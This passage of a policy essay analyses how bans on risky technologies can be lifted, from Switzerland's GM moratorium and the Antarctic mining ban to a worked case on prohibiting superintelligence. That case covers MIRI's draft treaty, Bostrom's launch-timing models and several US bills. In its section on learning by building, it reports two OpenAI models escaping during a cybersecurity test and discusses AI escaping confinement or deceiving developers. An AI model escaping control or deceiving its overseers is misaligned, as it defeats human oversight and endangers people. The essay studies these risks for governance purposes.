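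The Swiss have kept the moratorium deliberately. In 2025, the upper house approved the extension with no votes against and two abstentions, Swissinfo reported. People who want to sell food as free of genetic modification have a reason to keep the moratorium whatever safety studies find. Its drawbacks are also limited, because Switzerland allows imports of some modified soya and maize for food and feed. But the arrangement has worked poorly as a way of learning whether to lift a ban, because the expiry date made parliament vote every few years without making members return to the question the moratorium was supposed to answer.

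The latest extension may turn out differently. The Swiss government has drafted a law that would exempt plants made with some newer methods if they contain no genes from unrelated species. The law was still a draft in June 2026, after the EU had adopted its own rules, according to scienceindustries, a trade association that considers the bill too restrictive.

Swiss law also limits approvals to market a modified organism to ten years, and officials must consider any new evidence before renewing one. An expiry date makes sense for a crop that farmers can stop planting, but it would be useless for the nitrogen microbe, which would keep spreading after its approval expired.

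### Dates for heritable genome editing

Scientists have twice called for a fixed pause on heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in ways that the resulting child can pass on. The first call came after the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* that governments allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They said they did not want a permanent ban, and they exempted laboratory research that involved no pregnancy.

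Under the proposal, the worldwide pause on editing would have expired after five years, but editing would have stayed prohibited by default in each country. Any country that wanted to permit a particular use would first have had to give public notice and consult other countries for perhaps two years. It would also have had to assess openly whether the use was justified and establish that its own people broadly agreed.

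In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing (ISCT, 2025). Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* describes this as an extension of the earlier proposal. The organisations speak for many of the people who would develop such treatments. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists scientists, companies and patients among those they represent. They repeated the call that November, after reports of commercial efforts to normalise heritable editing. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the claim that the technology was ready.

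They gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few cases where editing would be needed as other therapies improve, and no global ethical consensus. Laboratory work could supply some of the safety evidence within ten years. Better alternatives would reduce what people lose by waiting, so they might justify a longer ban. Experiments cannot produce an ethical consensus, and there is no particular reason to expect one by 2035. If people still disagree then, supporters will have to decide whether they wanted a pause for research or a ban that lasts as long as anyone objects.

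The 2019 plan to let each country decide for itself suits genome editing better than it would suit the microbe. An edited gene passes from parents to children, so edits made in one country would spread to others slowly, through migration and marriage. If one country released the microbe, it would soon spread to neighbouring countries, whether or not they had agreed to it.

### Reviews that leave the ban in place

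A scheduled review gives people an occasion to reconsider a ban without the risk that the ban lapses by accident. Tremmel reports that fourteen American states review their constitutions this way, by regularly asking voters whether to call a convention to revise them. Most of these states ask every ten or twenty years. By a 1970 count, states had held 72 such votes, and voters had approved a convention in 29. Only 21 conventions followed, because incumbent politicians resisted the other eight.

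Some constitutional theorists would require the convention to meet at least once in every adult's lifetime. People may never start a difficult amendment procedure unless they have to, and those who have had a real chance to change a rule have less cause to complain that earlier generations imposed it on them. The old rule would stand unless the convention proposed a change after long public debate and voters approved it in a referendum. The members could be ordinary citizens chosen by lot, with expert advice and some seats reserved for minorities, which would make it harder for a party or an industry to control the outcome.

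Tremmel also rejects sunset clauses, but he proposes something smaller than a convention, a reform commission every 25 years. That is roughly how long it takes for new voters to outnumber those who adopted the constitution. The commission would sit for at most a year and suggest changes to particular clauses, so the country would never be without a constitution. Its proposals would go through the normal amendment procedure, which people could also use between commissions.

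A commission of this kind would suit a technology ban better than a full convention, because the question is narrow and partly scientific. It would also correct people's tendency, which Tremmel emphasises, to stick with existing rules without examining them. But it would not help if the amendment procedure is the obstacle. In one of Tremmel's examples, repeal requires 75 per cent of the vote, and between 67 and 74 per cent of citizens have wanted it for a century. A commission might persuade enough of the others to reach 75 per cent, but it might equally report every 25 years that most citizens want repeal but lack the votes to pass it.

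Supporters of a ban may fear that regular reviews will weaken it. Tremmel cites a study of 935 national constitutions, which found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend. This correlation may exist because stable countries find it easier to agree on amendments. Still, it gives supporters some reason to think that people are less likely to abandon a ban they can adjust.

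### What happens in Antarctica in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, although Herzog and Parson describe it as a fifty-year moratorium. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the belief that the ban ends in 2048 a common misconception. The ban is part of an environmental protocol that the Antarctic Treaty states adopted in 1991 and that took effect in January 1998. Fifty years after it took effect, the procedure for amending the protocol changes.

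Until 2048, lifting the mining ban requires the agreement of every consultative party, meaning the states that jointly govern Antarctica. After that, any one of them may demand a conference to review the protocol. The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25* sets out the full rules. A conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, provided that majority includes three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment takes effect only when three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including every one of the 1991 group. It must also contain a binding legal regime for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

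There were 26 consultative parties in 1991, so seven of them could prevent a conference from adopting an amendment, and any one could stop it from taking effect by refusing to ratify it. However, the walk-out clause described earlier weakens this last veto. The ban would formally remain in force, but the other parties could leave it in about 2053 at the earliest.

This leaves a state that opposes mining with an awkward choice. It can ratify and make mining possible under strict controls, or refuse and risk other states leaving and mining without those controls. The clause raises g by preventing a single government from keeping the ban in place forever, but the exit it opens doesn't depend on whether mining is safe. A treaty on a technology that spreads by itself, such as the nitrogen microbe, should not copy this clause.

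For now, the parties show little interest in using any of these routes. In 2016, they declared a "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the ban.

### Conditions that somebody can meet

A great merit of the condition for ending the Antarctic mining ban is that people who want to mine can try to meet it by negotiating a set of rules. In Switzerland, by contrast, politicians who wanted to keep the moratorium could refuse to pass the rules for growing both genetically modified and conventional crops. Anyone drafting a condition should therefore ask who can meet it, who can block it, and what each of them wants.

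The effect of meeting the condition also matters. The earlier sample clause lifted the ban on the microbe as soon as an independent panel certified a method that kills it in open soil within one season. This prevents a harmless microbe from staying banned because politicians fail to act. But a written condition is only a proxy for what people care about. The method might work in test plots but fail in wet clay, and the ban would still lapse. If the technology is very dangerous, it is safer for the panel's certificate to trigger a vote within a year, with the ban continuing unless the vote ends it.

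Conditions can also come in stages. Swiss law requires work on modified organisms to begin in sealed facilities, then move to field trials, and only then reach the market. Each step depends on evidence from the one before. These stages produce new knowledge as well as testing what is already known, although the first field trial of a self-spreading microbe might amount to releasing it.

### Deciding more than once

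Drafters who distrust their successors usually require a supermajority to end a ban. This protects the ban against a bare majority that forms in one bad year, but it protects less against error than it seems to. A b as high as 0.3 suggests that the signatories rely on the same faulty evidence or face the same pressure, and either can produce a large majority as easily as a small one.

Repeated confirmation spreads the decision over time or among different bodies. The ban ends only if each of n separate decisions goes in favour of lifting it. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them are favourable is 0.95ⁿ for a harmless microbe and 0.3ⁿ for a ruinous one. At a 0.6 chance that the microbe is harmless, the ban is then worth

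60 × 0.95ⁿ − 120 × 0.3ⁿ

A second decision lowers g only from 0.95 to about 0.90, but it lowers b from 0.3 to 0.09. The first column of values in the table shows the result. The next column adds a five-year delay before each further decision, with a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. The third column allows for shared mistakes. In it, there is a 20 per cent chance that a persistent error leads every decision-maker to approve a ruinous microbe, and otherwise each has a 12.5 per cent chance of approving it, which keeps b for a single decision at 0.3. The last column combines the delay with the shared error.

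| Decisions needed | Independent, no delay | Five years apart | Shared error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 43.4 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 27.3 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 13.8 |

Three decisions are best if they are independent and delay does no harm. A fourth would prevent a few more disasters, but this gain would be slightly smaller than the loss from keeping out a harmless microbe more often. If the decisions are more than about three years apart, two are better than three, and if they are more than about eighteen years apart, one is best. With the shared error, b can never fall below 0.2, so the ban can't be worth more than 57 − 24, or 33, however many confirmations are required.

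The calculation matters most when the stakes are high. If ruined soil meant a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, a ban that one decision could lift would be worth −303, making it worse than an irrevocable ban. Requiring three independent decisions would raise its value to 19, and requiring five would raise it to about 44. Someone who thinks b is too high can therefore often propose a more demanding procedure instead of removing the power to lift the ban. This doesn't work with the shared error, which keeps b at 0.2 or higher. The ban would then be worth −183 at best, and the irrevocable ban would still be better. Which ban is better therefore depends on whether successors can make their decisions independent enough.

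The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. If supporters of release may restart the three decisions after a refusal, one further attempt raises the value from about 48 to 52, because it lets through some harmless microbes that a reviewer wrongly rejected. Ten attempts reduce the value to about 31. A sensible rule might allow a second attempt and then require substantial new evidence for any more.

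It is hard to make two votes on the same question independent of each other. In Lithuania, the same members of parliament normally cast both votes needed for a constitutional amendment. Norway's constitution requires a general election between the proposal and the decision, so voters can replace the people who decide. By Tremmel's count, Norwegians have still changed their constitution about 200 times since 1814, while Americans have ratified 27 amendments to theirs.

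An election helps with political pressure but does little about a bad laboratory test. To catch a bad test, a second team would have to repeat the work with its own samples and methods, preferably with a different funder. Reviewers must also be willing to disagree, since a second panel that approves the microbe because the first one did only adds delay.

### The Swedish rule for nuclear waste

People who bury nuclear waste have the same two worries about later generations as people who write bans. Those generations may be too poor, distracted or careless to look after the waste, but they may also know better and want to do something else with it. In the 1980s, the Swedish government's advisers on nuclear waste proposed that a final store should make later controls and repairs unnecessary but not impossible, which deals with both worries.

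Sweden is building a store for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark, where copper canisters packed in clay will lie about 500 metres down in the bedrock. The rock and clay should keep the waste in place even if people forget about it, but people in 2300 can dig it up if they want the fuel or find a fault. Digging would be slow, expensive and hard to hide, so it would be difficult for a thief or a panicking government but manageable for a society that wanted the fuel for years. The depth therefore has much the same effect as requiring several confirmations before a ban ends.

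For a technology ban, the principle favours a ban that stays in force if nobody pays attention but that careful successors can still lift. It counts against automatic expiry, because each generation would have to act to remain safe, and against an irrevocable ban, because later people would have no way of lifting it.

The comparison has a limit, because a law needs inspectors to work and rock does not. The ban on the microbe will protect nobody if the governments of 2080 stop enforcing it. The people who write the ban can make it less dependent on enforcement by destroying live cultures and paying for cheaper fertiliser, so that releasing the microbe would take more effort and bring less reward. They can keep the research records so that their successors could make the microbe again.

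### Signs of an empty review or an impossible condition

A review or a condition can look reasonable in the text and do nothing in practice. Several signs suggest that a review has become a formality:

- Officials give a new reason for keeping the ban as soon as research answers the old one, as happened in Switzerland in 2013.
- Nobody has paid for new evidence since the last review, or the reviewers are under no obligation to read it.
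- Members extend the ban without substantive discussion, as the World Trade Organization's members do with their moratorium on certain intellectual property complaints.
- Legislators refuse to prepare the rules that they would need if the ban ended.
- A decision in favour of change leads nowhere, like the eight American conventions that voters approved and politicians never held.

A lopsided vote is not enough by itself, since nearly everyone may have thought about the ban and still want it.

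Other signs suggest that nobody will ever meet a condition:

- It demands proof that no harm is possible, as some proposals for AI come close to doing.
- The only evidence that could satisfy it would come from the act that the ban forbids.
- The text names nobody to certify the result, or it names a body without members or money, as with the American ethics board whose funding ran out in 1980.
- It requires a consensus that includes people who oppose the technology on principle, or it never says how anyone would measure agreement.
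- Familiar things would fail it. If ordinary fertiliser could not pass the test that a ban sets for the microbe, the test is probably too strict.

A judge can also ask the drafters what result would persuade them to lift the ban, and roughly when somebody might obtain it. If they cannot answer, they are in effect proposing a permanent ban. They may have good grounds for one, but they would have to argue that the technology is never worth having or that their successors would misjudge it. They could no longer defend the ban as a way of waiting for better information.

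## A worked case: prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence appeal that tens of thousands of people have signed. It calls for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

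A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty that could put such a prohibition into effect. In the accompanying paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say the prohibition should last until the dangers are under control, and their plan ends with the world building superintelligence safely. But the treaty as written is a permanent ban, because Article XV gives it unlimited duration and none of its fifteen articles includes a condition for lifting it. Those conditions appear only in the paper.

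The draft limits the amount of computation that developers may use to train an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, which may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
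| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Prohibited, with the same exception |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would have prohibited it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep larger clusters in monitored facilities, where the clusters could still run existing models.

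### What waiting is worth, and to whom

Bostrom calculates what launching superintelligence would do to the life expectancy of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would cure ageing. If everyone then faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the risk that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

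(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much people value distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

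Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Research on the nitrogen microbe could only reveal the danger, but research on AI safety can also reduce it. In his model, the risk falls by a constant proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

0.0243 / (0.025 + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, 0.025 is today's yearly death rate and 0.0243 is the reduction in that rate after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. If it halves every year, they should wait about four years and launch at about 3 per cent. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, they should launch at once, because they would die faster than the technology became safer.

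In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had argued that very long delays can be worth accepting for a small cut in existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The two papers differ so sharply because they count different people, and *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay would use up a ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million. A cut of one percentage point would justify waiting up to ten million years.

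The next table compares three courses of action under the assumptions of the 2026 model. The comparison assumes that a century of work removes all the risk and that no other disaster ends humanity.

| Course | Average further years for people now alive | The same, discounted at 3% a year | Chance that people in 2200 have safe superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now at a 20% risk | 1,120 | 26.0 | 80% |
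| Launch safely in 100 years | 152 | 18.2 | 100% |
| Never launch | 40 | 18.2 | 0% |

With discounting, a century's pause is worth only about three weeks more than a permanent ban to the average person now alive. Without discounting, the gap is large because the model makes a simplification: it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying at every age, so 8 per cent of people alive today would survive another century. In reality, hardly anyone would. If one person in a thousand did, the launch would add 1.4 years to the average.

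A century's pause and a permanent ban would both deprive people alive today of nearly everything they could have gained from superintelligence. The difference between them is enormous for people born in 2150, so the risk that a long pause becomes permanent falls mostly on later generations.

### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves future people out of his analysis after spending much of his career emphasising them. Bostrom says that he has left them for later work and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if politicians might act on it.

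Häggström also argues that the model misrepresents what living people want. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom allows for this with a mild form of risk aversion, but in the simple comparison above it lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 per cent, which would not satisfy Häggström.

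His other complaint is about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A healthy majority could then keep a possible cure from the dying, and Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. But a launch could kill people who refused the gamble, whereas a pause leaves them facing the risks they already had. That is a good reason to demand more agreement for a launch than for a pause, but a weaker defence of a permanent ban, which also takes the choice from people who would later have agreed to a launch.

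### Who could lift the prohibition

The signatories of the Statement also want public consent, but they don't say how to measure it. The Future of Life Institute published an American poll alongside the Statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A later poll could show that opinion had changed, but the Statement doesn't say whether a poll would be enough or whether one country's public could decide for the rest.

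The Statement also does not name anyone to declare that scientists have reached a consensus. Its first condition, taken literally, is very demanding, since scientists would have to agree that people will develop superintelligence safely, which depends on the developers' conduct as well as their methods. The two conditions are only a minimum, so the prohibition could continue after both were met.

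Some signatories would probably never agree that the conditions hold. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral and unnecessary. Bengio, by contrast, writes of learning how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The coalition therefore includes both people who want to wait for a solution and people who oppose the goal itself. Similar coalitions kept several earlier moratoria in place after the stated reasons for them had weakened.

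Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would build the system cautiously. An outside panel could check the record and the controls, but it is much harder to see how experts could agree that a method works on superintelligence before anyone has built one. Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may also want to solve unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability first. If governments insisted on all these conditions, the prohibition could easily last forever.

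Even if the conditions held, lifting the ban would require amending the treaty. Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means", and Article II defines it as any AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction, so even a perfectly obedient system with that ability would be illegal. An amendment takes effect when every member of an Executive Council approves it, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Other countries could recommend changes but would have no vote.

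The treaty requires a conference every three years to review whether the treaty is achieving its purposes, but the review would not cover whether the world still needs it. The technical body could raise the computation limits unless the United States or China vetoed the change, so the prohibition might loosen step by step before anyone formally decided to lift it.

### What the limits would let anyone learn

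The draft treaty would permit a good deal of safety research. Scientists could study existing models, train new ones within the treaty's limits and work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. It would also test new models itself, but would keep the detailed results secret unless releasing them might reduce the risk of extinction.

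Article VIII forbids or controls research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which would soon make a limit on computation alone ineffective. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without oversight.

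The same research can make a system both safer and more capable. A better way of training an AI to follow instructions, for example, may also make it better at everything people instruct it to do. Officials would have to decide whether each such project was permitted, controlled or prohibited. Nobody could teach or publish prohibited work, and states would keep track of what former AI researchers did for a living. Cautious scientists might avoid borderline projects, which may include some of the most useful safety research.

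The articles don't require anyone to do or fund alignment research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty as buying time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds", but a government could comply fully without funding any. This would be easy to fix, since the draft already requires members to support research on monitoring chips, and a similar article could cover alignment.

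### Learning by waiting or by building

People who accept that the world needs more safety research still disagree about whether to do it before or after building the systems. Bostrom would move quickly until developers could build AI that matches humans at nearly everything, and then pause before using it widely. Until then, researchers have to guess how the final system will work, but once they have it, they can run it in confinement, look for faults and use its own abilities to help. He expects safety research to advance very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and then more slowly as the easier problems run out. A pause at that stage would add more safety for each year of delay than a pause now.

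He also models safety tests. The system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after repeated failures, which works better than fixing a launch date in advance. The tests identify a very dangerous system fairly well, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

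Scher and colleagues think developers must stop before they train a superintelligent system. If a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors have to control every computer that runs it as well as every computer that could train another. They also doubt that early human-level AI could safely take over alignment research. It might be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one would be more dangerous to rely on. Developers would also have to either trust the AI or get honest work out of a system that was trying to deceive them.

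Suppose that decades of waiting would reduce the risk of extinction from 50 to 25 per cent, while building the system and studying it would reduce the risk to 10 per cent. If e is the chance that the system escapes and destroys humanity during that study, the chance of surviving is 0.9 × (1 − e), compared with 0.75 for waiting. Building first is safer only if e is below about 17 per cent. Bostrom's case therefore depends on reliable confinement as well as fast learning.

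The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped during a cybersecurity test, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Theorists had long warned of such behaviour, but developers could study it in actual systems only because they had built them. The incident also showed that a leading company could fail to confine its own models, which makes it harder to assume that e is small for a much more capable one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the large technology companies admit they may be unable to control the increasingly powerful models they are releasing, so years of building have not yet given them that control.

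Much of the remaining evidence is expert opinion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that people who do not build AI systems every day are badly wrong about how often neat theories fail. Häggström replies that Amodei should then explain which predictions of disaster are mistaken and why. Bostrom assumes his burst of progress without measuring it, and Scher and colleagues do not estimate how fast alignment research would advance under their limits. Nobody has shown that either route is faster, but only building first can cause a disaster while people are still learning.

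The case for stopping first may also have weakened since the drafters made it. In August 2025, they thought existing models probably couldn't do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and leave most AI use alone. Companies have since released much stronger models. A treaty signed now would probably need tighter control over how people use AI, which the drafters say would be more invasive.

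### One regime for the whole world

Under the draft treaty, one council would make the decision for nearly everyone. Suppose the United States and China would each approve a safe superintelligence with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and that they judge independently. If both must agree, the chance of approving a safe system, g, is 0.64, and the chance of approving an unsafe one, b, is 0.09. Without a treaty, either could go ahead alone, so the chance that somebody builds a safe system is 0.96 and an unsafe one 0.51. Requiring both to agree therefore cuts the chance of an unsafe system by about 82%, but the chance of a safe one by only a third.

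Shared evidence would weaken this protection, as it would for the microbe, because both governments would see the same test results from the technical body. Either could also refuse to lift the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a dispute over Taiwan or a fear that the other would benefit more. If the council grew to five members with the same probabilities, b would fall almost to zero, but g would also fall, to 0.33.

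Article XV makes it nearly impossible for a country to regain the choice by leaving the treaty. The country must give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other members may still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These rules keep b low because they prevent a single government from lawfully deciding for the whole world. But a government convinced by good evidence that superintelligence is safe can do little except persuade the United States and China.

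This is a serious objection on grounds of sovereignty. People in Brazil or Nigeria, and their grandchildren, would live under a rule that their governments could neither amend nor safely leave. Launching a superintelligence could take even more choices from them, but that doesn't justify giving them no vote on when the prohibition ends.

Bostrom also fears that the machinery needed to enforce a worldwide ban could lead towards a global totalitarian state. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. Either outcome would affect how far anyone should trust the successors. To protect its power, an authoritarian government might keep the ban or secretly break it.

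The treaty may also end much sooner than its text suggests. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left in 2019. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere may one day have to choose between keeping the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

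### Newer proposals in Congress

American legislators have since proposed several forms of restraint. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, combines two of them. MeriTalk reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until Congress sets federal safety rules. Congress could end the pause by passing those rules into law, and a later Congress could repeal the permanent ban like any other statute.

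The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people who try to evade the bill's prohibitions, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A new agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Without them, it might achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

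An earlier Senate bill, tracked in Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Legislators can meet this condition too, although they could easily disagree about whether a particular law "safeguards the public".

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would instead require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it, according to the Office of Representative Lieu. This would preserve the option of stopping later while companies go on building and learning. The option is worth something only if a warning arrives while people can still act on it, and it would not work on a model whose weights anyone can download. *A Draft of a Treaty,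 with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, advises against merely keeping the option to halt AI research later, arguing that the danger probably won't become much clearer in time.

### A judgement, and what would reverse it

To compare a prohibition with launching now, let a human future without superintelligence be worth 1 and extinction 0, and suppose that safe superintelligence would make the future W times as good. Launching now at a risk x is then worth W × (1 − x). Suppose also that researchers under a prohibition have a 0.9 chance of eventually finding a safe way to build it. The prohibition is worth

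1 + 0.9g(W − 1) − 0.1b

This leaves out the cost of delay, which is tiny for later generations but not for the living.

| Course | Safe superintelligence doubles the value of the future | It multiplies the value by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at a 10% risk | 1.80 | 9.0 |
| Launch now at a 20% risk | 1.60 | 8.0 |
| Launch now at a 50% risk | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Prohibition with g = 0.64 and b = 0.09 | 1.57 | 6.2 |
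| Prohibition with g = 0.9 and b = 0.09 | 1.80 | 8.3 |
| Irrevocable ban | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The more people expect to gain from superintelligence, the more they should worry that a prohibition will never be lifted. With g at 0.64, a prohibition beats launching now only if today's risk is above 22 per cent when W is 2, or 38 per cent when W is 10. With g at 0.9, the thresholds fall to 10 and 17 per cent. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at between 10 and 25 per cent, and Bengio said 20 per cent in 2023. Bengio's figure is above both thresholds when g is 0.9 and below both when g is 0.64, so the terms for lifting the prohibition could decide whether it is worth having.

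Someone who gives weight to later generations and puts the present risk at about 20 per cent should therefore support a prohibition on superintelligence, but only if its terms make it very likely to be lifted when it should be. The MIRI draft is the better starting point because it has institutions that could make that decision. It should state the conditions for lifting the prohibition in its articles, require members to fund alignment research, and name an independent panel to assess the results. It should also require the conference held every three years to vote on whether the prohibition is still needed. The Statement's demand is reasonable, but it would need all of these provisions and institutions before it could serve as law.

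This judgement would reverse under several different assumptions. If only people now alive count and they do not discount the future, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months. If they discount at 3 per cent, the justified wait is longer but still under three years. If deaths from ageing fell sharply without superintelligence, much longer waits would be acceptable to people now alive.

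If today's risk is well below 10 per cent, launching is better even for later generations. The same is true at a 20 per cent risk if the research limits reduce the chance of finding a safe method from 0.9 to 0.5, even when g is 0.9. If governments could not enforce the prohibition, it would mainly hold back careful developers.

An irrevocable ban would be the best choice for someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence can never be safe. With g at 0.9 and b at 0.09, they would have to put the chance of finding a safe method below about 9 per cent if W is 2, or about 1 per cent if W is 10. The ban would also suit someone who, like some of the Statement's signatories, thinks that even a safe superintelligence would add nothing worth having.
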